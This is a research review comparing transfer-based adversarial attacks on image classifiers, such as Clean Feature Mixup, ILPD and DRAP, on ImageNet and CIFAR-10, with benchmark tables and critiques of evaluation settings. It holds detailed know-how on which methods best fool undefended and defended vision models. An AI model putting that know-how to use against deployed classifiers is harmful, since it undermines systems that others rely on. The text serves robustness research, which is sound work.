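Su and colleagues tested whether reliance on a few parameters causes poor transfer, which a correlation cannot show. They reduced the reliance by masking the most important parameters at every step of the attack and checked whether transfer improved. The averages cover 16 models, including the source, ResNet-50.

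| Share of parameters masked | Approximate number | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (RDI) | 0 | 42.0 |
| 0.001% | 256 | 38.9 |
| 0.01% | 2,560 | 36.7 |
| 0.1% | 25,600 | 27.7 |
| 1% | 256,000 | 0.2 |

No amount of masking beat plain RDI. This counts against the simplest explanation, that a few parameters weaken the attack and removing them fixes the problem. A broader version could still hold, because masking the top parameters also makes the source model a worse classifier, and the attack may shift to the next most important parameters.

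RaPA is an intervention too, and it improves survival, evenness and transfer together. But it also gives the attack a different model at every step, so the ensemble explanation fits its success equally well. The CFM ablations are ambiguous in the same way, because they show that other images' features help but not that they make the attack use more features.

### Agreement between gradients

The evidence for aligned gradients comes mainly from Li and colleagues, who found that ILPD kept the gradients of paired networks more similar. Their experiment swapping in parts of the victim's gradient is stronger evidence that misaligned gradients hurt transfer. Neither experiment used features from other images, and Byun and colleagues did not measure alignment for CFM.

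Attackers cannot align a source model with a victim they cannot inspect, but they can look for an image on which several source models agree. The common weakness attack (CWA) does this by rewarding similar gradients across its sources, and it also searches for a flat region. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, CWA with four convolutional sources scored a mean of 43.2% over nine other models and defences, compared with 52.2% for averaging the same sources.

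Zheng and colleagues found the opposite with a more varied set of five sources, including a transformer and two adversarially trained models. CWA averaged 34.5% over 31 victims, compared with 30.1% for the momentum attack. Directions shared by very different sources are more likely to transfer to a new victim, since those shared by similar sources may be specific to that kind of network. Because CWA also optimizes for flatness, neither result isolates the effect of alignment.

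### Does mixing imitate an ensemble?

Zheng and colleagues interpret input transformations and randomly altered networks as ways to simulate additional source models with little computation, which should reduce the discrepancy between source and victim models that appears in their bound. Their own attack, DRAP, uses real models instead. They trained five networks of different kinds for another 40 epochs at a high learning rate and saved a copy of each after every epoch, which gave 200 source models. Each attack step used one of them.

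Without its search for flat regions, DRAP averaged a 43.6% success rate over the 31 victims in untargeted attacks. The momentum attack, run on only the five original networks, reached 30.1%. The gap suggests that variety among the source models helps a lot, but DRAP also ran for 200 steps instead of 10. The extra training may also have made each copy a better source.

It is less clear whether altered copies of one network can provide this variety. The next table gives average success rates for untargeted attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, counting only the four transformers and five defences as targets. None of these was a source for any of the attacks.

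| Attack | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Momentum attack on ResNet-50 | 27.7 |
| Ghost networks | 30.1 |
| MUP, which masks unimportant parameters | 34.1 |
| DHF, random light mixing at many layers | 38.5 |
| ILPD, fixed heavy mixing at one layer | 52.2 |
| Momentum attack on four real models | 52.2 |

Ghost networks gain little, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the limited diversity of their random variants. The benchmark lists ghost networks among the attacks that use four source models, but their success rate on VGG-16, one of the four, is only 77.4%, which suggests that the attack used ResNet-50 alone. Su and colleagues also found ghost networks weak in targeted attacks. Even with random resizing and extra steps, they averaged 29.7%, compared with 42.0% for RDI.

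ILPD is harder to reconcile with the ensemble explanation. Its fixed mixing creates little variety apart from any noise in the clean features, yet ILPD matches an attack on four real models. Its success therefore probably doesn't come from attacking many different models.

CFM's random mixtures are much more varied, so the explanation may still apply to CFM. Su and colleagues ran CFM and RaPA on five real convolutional networks at once and tested the resulting images on five transformers and CLIP.

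| Attack | One source (%) | Five sources (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 32.2 | 60.7 |
| RaPA | 45.0 | 63.3 |

With five source models, RaPA's lead shrinks from 12.8 points to 2.6, as expected if random pruning mostly adds variety that real models can provide instead. CFM gains 28.5 points from the extra sources, so its mixtures are at best a partial substitute for other networks. The comparison does not include a plain RDI attack on the same five sources, which would show how much mixing still adds.

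### Does mixing find flatter regions?

Several attacks search for flat regions directly, by penalising steep gradients or by testing points near the current image. On the same nine victims in the benchmark, MEF reached 69.7% and PGN 62.0%, far above the momentum attack's 27.7%. GNP penalises steep gradients as PGN does, but reached only 32.0%. It is unclear how much of each gain comes from flatness, because the benchmark does not measure how flat the region around each finished image is, and methods that sample nearby points also average more gradients.

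Zheng and colleagues ran a cleaner test by switching off the flatness search in DRAP while keeping its 200 sources. For each source, the search finds the small change to the image that most weakens the attack, then computes the gradient at the changed image. They combined DRAP with four other attacks and averaged the results over the 31 victims.

| DRAP combined with | With flatness search (%) | Without it (%) | Gain (points) |
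|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 46.1 | 43.6 | 2.5 |
| TI | 46.5 | 44.3 | 2.2 |
| DI | 51.2 | 50.1 | 1.1 |
| Admix | 46.8 | 45.7 | 1.1 |

The search helps in every case, but much less than expected if flatness were the main reason for good transfer. It helps more on undefended transformers and related designs, where it adds 6.3 points to the I-FGSM version. The smaller gains with DI and Admix suggest that varying the input already provides part of the same benefit. The search also needs up to five extra gradients per step, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

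How an attack searches for flatness also matters. When Zheng and colleagues used one weakening change for all source models instead of a separate one for each, success on undefended transformers and related designs rose from 42.6% with DRAP to 47.0%. But success fell on adversarially trained models, and the overall average was 43.9%, barely above the average with no flatness search.

Adding a flatness search can reduce transfer. With the five original networks as sources, adding RAP, an earlier version of the search, lowered the average from 45.1% to 41.5% for SIA and from 32.6% to 31.1% for Admix, but raised the averages for DI and TI by about two points each. SIA and Admix already disturb the image heavily, so adding RAP may disturb it too much. None of these tests included feature mixing, so they support flatness as a cause of transfer in general but don't establish that it is why CFM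 works.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would change one proposed cause at a time, using the same source, images, loss and number of gradients. Standard CFM and plain RDI would be the two reference points. Four other versions could then show which cause accounts for the gap between them:

- Draw every step's mixture from a fixed pool of 1, 10 or 300 mixtures of equal average strength. If CFM works as an ensemble, transfer should rise with the size of the pool.
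- Remove the mixing and penalise sharpness until the finished images are as flat as CFM's. If flatness is the cause, this should close most of the gap.
- Remove the mixing and limit how much any one channel can contribute to the target logit. If using more features is the cause, this should close most of the gap instead.
- Remove the mixing and add a term that aligns the source's gradient with a victim's. No real attacker could do this, but it would show how much transfer improves when alignment reaches the level that CFM produces.

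For every version, the experimenter would also record each proposed cause: how many channels the source can lose before the image fails, how similar the gradients are on other victims, and how much the loss rises after small pixel changes. Without these records, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a sharpness penalty helps directly or might help only because it also makes the attack use more features. The channel test should compare images with equal leads for the target class and check that the reduced source still recognises ordinary photographs, to avoid the main weakness of the pruning test.

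One run over the 1,000 standard images would take only about 23 minutes on a single graphics card, at the speed Liang and colleagues measured for CFM.

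## How the methods compare on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Most of the success rates so far come from papers that introduced one of the attacks they compared, and the victims and settings differ between papers. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares attacks under common settings, using the ImageNet-compatible set shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and a budget of 16/255. Most attacks used a ResNet-50 as the source. The thirteen evaluation models were this ResNet-50, seven undefended victims (three convolutional networks and four transformers) and five defences.

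One of the five defences is an adversarially trained model. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to remove the adversarial perturbation from an image before it is classified.

### Untargeted results

The first column of figures shows the published averages, which include the source. The other two are calculated from the results for individual models.

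| Attack | All 13 models (%) | Seven undefended victims (%) | Five defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| DHF | 49.4 | 51.2 | 36.9 |
| Admix | 56.6 | 61.1 | 41.7 |
| ILPD | 63.3 | 69.7 | 45.5 |
| BFA | 71.6 | 80.7 | 52.3 |
| L2T | 76.4 | 85.5 | 59.2 |
| MEF | 77.5 | 86.7 | 60.3 |
| DRA | 86.4 | 88.2 | 82.3 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 96.5 | 82.0 |

The two feature-mixing attacks, DHF and ILPD, improve on the momentum attack but rank far below the best attacks in the table. ILPD is third among attacks that alter the objective, behind the feature attacks BFA and P2FA. DHF ranks well down among attacks that modify the model. DRA leads that category by retraining the source model so that its gradients better reflect the distribution of natural images. Against the defences, DRA does as well as OPS, which leads the whole table.

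The defence column overstates the strength of weak attacks. I-FGSM fools a standard vision transformer on only 7.5% of images, yet it scores 39.7% against the adversarially trained model. Nearly every other untargeted attack scores between 38% and 51% against that model, with OPS and DRA the main exceptions. The benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, so the model probably misclassifies more than a third of the images even without an attack.

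The attacks also differ greatly in computation. Every iterative untargeted attack gets ten steps, but the number of gradients per step is not fixed. The momentum attack and DHF compute one per step, while Admix with its original settings computes 15, or 150 in all. Extra gradients alone can improve results a lot. Random resizing averages 49.6%, and DEM, a version that averages the gradient over several sizes at every step, reaches 68.1%. That 18.5-point gain is larger than DHF's 11.1-point gain over the momentum attack.

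Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use. They also advise against ranking attacks across categories, because an attacker can combine methods from several. This advice matters for feature mixing because it needs little computation and most researchers already add it to an input transformation.

### Targeted results

| Attack | All 13 models (%) | Source (%) | Seven undefended victims (%) | Five defences (%) |
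|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 14.8 | 57.2 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) | 37.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 11.1 |
| OPS | 37.7 | 84.4 | 23.7 | 47.9 |
| Everywhere | 41.3 | 99.8 | 54.0 | 11.8 |
| L2T | 56.6 | 100.0 | 77.6 | 18.5 |

CFM leads its own category by a wide margin, but it trails Everywhere, which attacks many small regions of the image at once. CFM is also 19 points behind L2T, although L2T was not designed for targeted attacks. L2T beats CFM on all seven undefended victim models. On the standard vision transformer, L2T reaches 41.5% and CFM reaches 21.6%.

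Almost all targeted attacks fail against four of the five defences. The exception is HGD, which accounts for nearly all of CFM's 11.1% success rate. L2T succeeds on 86.8% of images against HGD and on less than 3% against each of the others.

OPS has the same overall average as CFM, but it does better against defences and only half as well on undefended victims. It reaches the target class on 36% to 70% of images, depending on the defence. This may be because OPS disturbs its images with random perturbations throughout the run, which could make them rely less on the fine detail that a cleaning step removes.

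### One attack, two very different scores

Byun and colleagues reported that VGG-16 assigned CFM images computed on a ResNet-50 to the target class 84.7% of the time. In the benchmark, the same attack with the same architectures succeeded 54.2% of the time. Both teams used the same 1,000 photographs, so chance can explain only a few percentage points of the difference. The table compares all five victim models that appear in both papers.

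| Victim | Byun and colleagues (%) | Wang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 84.7 | 54.2 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 81.5 | 62.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 65.5 | 46.9 |
| PiT | 24.7 | 38.1 |
| ViT | 4.3 | 21.6 |

The benchmark's figures are lower for the three convolutional networks and higher for the two transformers. A harder test would have lowered all of them, so there has been a change in which victims the source resembles.

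The most likely cause is the source model's weights. Both teams report using ResNet-50, but several sets of trained weights exist for it. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer set from TorchVision, a standard library of pretrained models. These weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. Byun and colleagues took their weights from the same library some years earlier and probably used the older set. A more robust source could favour changes that also work on transformers, as with mild adversarial training. The victim models may differ too, since "ViT" can refer to any of several trained networks.

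Image size is a weaker explanation. Shrinking the images to 224 pixels cuts the number of adjustable values from about 268,000 to 151,000. With the same limit on each value, the attacker has fewer possible changes to choose from, which could explain some of the drop but not the rise on transformers.

The transformations used with CFM could matter more than either. In the original tests, with the standard ResNet-50 as the source, leaving out random resizing cut CFM's average success rate on ten difficult victims from 42.8% to 9.3%. The benchmark paper gives momentum as the default and leaves the details of each attack to its code. CFM does well in the benchmark on MobileNet-v2, PiT and ViT, which were among those ten victims, so either the benchmark kept the resizing or the new weights made up for its absence.

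Saving adversarial images as PNG files probably has little effect on the results. Researchers often test attacks on unrounded pixel values in memory, whereas a real attacker submits a saved image, whose values are whole numbers. If the original values are whole numbers and each step is exactly 2, as in the tests by Byun and colleagues, saving as PNG loses nothing. The benchmark's steps of 1.6 produce fractions, but rounding changes each value by at most 0.5, about 3% of the budget. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, which could weaken the attack more. Wang and colleagues recommend saving images as PNG or JPEG before testing but do not measure the effect.

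Papers also differ in how the victim model preprocesses images. In practice, a ResNet-50 classifier usually resizes its input to 256 pixels and then crops the central 224. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of skipping these steps. For I-FGSM images generated on a ResNet-50, average victim accuracy was 86.2% without the usual preprocessing and 87.8% with it, so skipping it makes classifiers look slightly more vulnerable than they would be in use.

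### Gains that disappear against a stronger baseline

TA-Bench is a benchmark from the team that also devised ILPD. It covers more than 30 attacks, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 5,000 images that all the main victim models classify correctly. Ten models, including four transformers, each serve as the source.

The best combination of simple techniques the team found adds random noise, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. Averaged over the ten sources, it cut victim accuracy from 91.6% under I-FGSM to 42.4%. The team then added more elaborate methods to both baselines. This table gives the average accuracy of nine victims with a ResNet-50 source, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

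| Added method | With I-FGSM (%) | With the strong combination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| FIA | 68.5 | 38.2 |
| NAA | 70.3 | 38.0 |
| SGM | 72.6 | 32.0 |
| DRA | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| LGV | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| More Bayesian attack | 63.4 | 27.1 |

FIA and NAA, which both attack features according to their influence on the classification, compare well with I-FGSM but make the strong combination slightly worse when added to it. Adding DRA makes it much worse, although DRA ranks high in the 2026 benchmark. Adding SGM, which takes more of the gradient from skip connections, still helps a little. Adding the more Bayesian attack, which samples many versions of the source's weights, helps the most.

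Li and colleagues also looked at three methods that average many gradients per step, including variance tuning (VT). They compared each method with a plain baseline that used the same kind of random changes to the image and the same number of gradients. All three baselines did better than the methods they were matched to. The gains therefore seem to come from the averaging, not from the more complicated idea each paper proposed.

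TA-Bench includes neither CFM nor ILPD, but earlier tests give some idea of how they would fare. Byun and colleagues always compared CFM with attacks that already used random resizing, blurring and momentum, a much stronger baseline than I-FGSM. In the original ILPD paper, Li and colleagues found that ILPD raised the average success rate across 12 victims from 21.0% to 54.8% without random resizing, and from 44.6% to 63.2% with it. Random resizing therefore shrinks the gain from about 34 points to 19, which is still substantial, though adding blurring and momentum might reduce it further.

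### Is a budget of 16/255 too generous?

In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues criticised the usual test in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They argue that an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255 can succeed just by degrading the image, so that many models misclassify it without sharing any particular weakness. They recommend a budget of 4/255, or targeted attacks, on images that every model classifies correctly beforehand.

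The experiment used 500 images and a ResNet-50 source model. The table shows averages over three victim models, one modern convolutional network (ConvNeXt) and two transformers.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 (%) | Untargeted, 4/255 (%) | Targeted, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

The large drop does not show that the attacks worked only by distorting the images, because a smaller budget weakens every kind of attack, including one that exploits a real weakness shared by the models. PGD, a plain iterative attack, fools the victim models on just 6.2% of images at the larger budget, so changes of that size do not break a classifier by themselves. A better control would apply each attack's perturbations to images other than the ones they were made for. If the victim models still failed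 as often, the damage would come from distortion.

The targeted results are a better test of transfer, since a degraded image would rarely be classified as one chosen class out of a thousand. However, the paper lists ten steps for both targeted and untargeted attacks, and targeted attacks on ImageNet need hundreds. The near-zero targeted success rates may therefore be due more to the small number of steps than to poor transfer.

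In another of their results, plain PGD from an adversarially trained Swin-B, a transformer, had an average success rate of 78.5% on four undefended classifiers with the larger budget. OPS from the standard ResNet-50 reached 71.9% on three of them. A ranking of attacks from one source model can therefore be a poor guide to the strongest threat an attacker could pose.

This criticism applies most to the untargeted half of the February benchmark. CFM's results are targeted, and the original tests of ILPD used budgets of 8/255 and 4/255.

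### BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, covers both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It evaluated 30 transfer attacks, both targeted and untargeted. On ImageNet it used the same 1,000 images that most other researchers use, with five source models and 17 victim models. On CIFAR-10 it used all 10,000 test images, with four source models and nine victim models, one of them adversarially trained.

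The BlackboxBench paper ranks attacks on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 source, and the CIFAR-10 scores are on an online leaderboard. SIA, which transforms each block of the image separately, was the best untargeted attack, the "more Bayesian" attack was the best targeted one, and NAA was the best feature attack. Paired with an attack on several real models at once, SIA reached 78.5%, the best of 98 pairs. In the 2026 benchmark, SIA is still slightly ahead of PGN, the best optimisation method in BlackboxBench under the usual kind of budget, but newer attacks do better than both.

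Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that success rates varied little between them, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain large disagreements between papers. The perturbation budget matters much more. Attacks that target meaningful features, such as FIA and NAA, needed a larger budget than other attacks to do well, so moving to 4/255 would change the order of the attacks as well as their scores.

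### Clean Feature Mixup on CIFAR-10

The defended victims that Byun and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10 are ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. One defense, DVERGE, trains the ensemble members to have different weaknesses, and another, GAL, trains them to have misaligned gradients. With a ResNet-50 source, CFM raised the targeted success rate from 14.9% to 59.3% against DVERGE and from 13.5% to 54.9% against GAL. The average over all nine victims, including five ordinary convolutional networks, rose from 57.6% to 89.3%.

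The table shows average transfer rates that exclude the source model. Every attack includes random resizing. The appendix adds other source models, which change how the methods compare.

| Attack | ResNet-50 source (%) | DenseNet-121 source (%) | Inception-v3 source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only (RDI) | 57.6 | 32.2 | 19.5 |
| SI | 64.1 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| Admix with five darkened copies | 69.0 | 46.3 | 39.1 |
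| VT | 76.5 | 51.5 | 42.4 |
| CFM | 89.3 | 82.9 | 35.1 |
| CFM with SI | 90.8 | 84.8 | 49.0 |

With Inception-v3 as the source model, CFM only matches SI and falls behind Admix and VT. Its success rate against the DVERGE ensemble is only 8.3%, compared with 5.0% for RDI, so its headline result against that ensemble depends on having a suitable source model.

CFM trails VT and this version of Admix partly because it uses less computation. With Inception-v3, CFM takes 2.0 seconds per image, VT takes 10.4 and Admix takes 30.9. CFM with SI takes 8.8 seconds and outperforms both VT and Admix.

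On CIFAR-10, unlike on ImageNet, CFM also improves success on the source model itself. The rate rises from 92.9% to 100% for DenseNet-121 and from 86.7% to 94.7% for Inception-v3. Plain RDI had not finished fitting these two sources after 300 steps. CFM's advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot come only from reducing overfitting to the source model. Some of it seems to come from making the attack more effective.

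### ILPD on the two datasets

Li and colleagues found that ILPD performed best of the methods they compared in untargeted attacks on both datasets. It beat the runner-up, ILA++ (a later version of the intermediate level attack), by 10.07 percentage points on ImageNet and 3.88 on CIFAR-10.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
| Images | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Victims | 13 | 7 |
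| Budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| I-FGSM (%) | 22.4 | 48.6 |
| Random resizing (%) | 46.9 | 53.5 |
| ILA++ (%) | 47.0 | 58.9 |
| ILPD (%) | 57.1 | 62.8 |

ILPD turned 19% of ILA++'s failures into successes on ImageNet but only 9% on CIFAR-10, so having less room to improve doesn't fully explain its smaller margin on CIFAR-10. Another reason may be that the CIFAR-10 victims are all convolutional, while about half of the ImageNet victims are transformers or other newer designs. On those newer designs, I-FGSM succeeds on less than 10% of images and ILPD gains a lot.

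Against four robust ImageNet models, ILPD had an average success rate of 24.7%, compared with 10.6% for I-FGSM. Most of that gain came from one EfficientNet, where ILPD raised the success rate from 10.9% to 50.0%. The gain was only 2.3 points on a robust ResNet-50 and 1.3 points on a robust transformer.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

Targeted attacks succeed by chance more often on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, than on ImageNet, which has 1,000, so CFM's 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.0% on convolutional ImageNet victims do not show that it works better on small images. An attack that makes a victim err on 90% of images, with no control over which wrong class it outputs, would still hit its target on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, since there are nine wrong classes, but on only about 0.1% of ImageNet images. RDI's 14.9% against DVERGE may include a fair number of these chance hits, but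 CFM's 59.3% is too high to be mostly chance.

The same perturbation budget also means different things on the two datasets. A 299-pixel image has about 87 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072, so an attacker has far fewer values to change on CIFAR-10. Byun and colleagues kept the budget at 16/255 on both datasets, although 8/255 is more usual for CIFAR-10. The ILPD tests used half the ImageNet budget on CIFAR-10. Comparing the two papers would therefore mix results from a generous budget with results from a strict one.

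The attack settings also differ between the datasets. Byun and colleagues raised CFM's mixing probability from 0.1 to 0.25 for CIFAR-10 because, they say, a dataset with only ten classes needs more mixing. By contrast, ILPD worked best with a smaller share of clean features on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The two methods used different source models on CIFAR-10, so the number of classes may not explain either difference.

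Some input transformations are poorly suited to CIFAR-10's small images. Byun and colleagues could not use ODI, CFM's strongest competitor on ImageNet, so it is missing from the CIFAR-10 table. They also left out RDI's final shrinking step. RDI beat the older DI by nearly 12 points on ImageNet, counting the source model, but the two are level on CIFAR-10. In the ILPD tests, random resizing added 24.5 points to I-FGSM on ImageNet and only 4.9 on CIFAR-10.

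Finally, the CIFAR-10 victims are more alike than the ImageNet ones. Neither paper tests a transformer on CIFAR-10, although transformers are the victims on which ImageNet attacks succeed least often. In the CFM tests, the source and all five ordinary victims also come from one collection of pretrained models, so they may share a training recipe. This similarity doesn't necessarily make transfer easy, as the poor results from Inception-v3 show.

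### Which rankings hold on both datasets

The percentages are not comparable across the two datasets, but the order of the attacks is. On both datasets, CFM beats RDI and single-copy Admix from all three sources that the tests share (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3). Adding SI to CFM helps on both datasets when the source is ResNet-50 or Inception-v3. The sources also rank in the same order on both datasets, with ResNet-50 the best of the three and Inception-v3 the worst under RDI.

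For untargeted attacks, ILPD ranks first and ILA++ second on both datasets, while I-FGSM and the translation-invariant method rank last. The rank correlation between the two datasets is 0.79 across the eleven attacks that Li and colleagues tested on both. The order changes mostly in the middle, where random resizing falls from third on ImageNet to sixth on CIFAR-10.

CFM does not always beat attacks that need more compute. With Inception-v3 as the source model, its average success rate is about twice VT's on ImageNet but lower than VT's on CIFAR-10. The ranking of VT and SI also differs between the datasets. With ResNet-50 as the source, SI leads by 4.5 points on ImageNet, while VT leads by 12.4 points on CIFAR-10.
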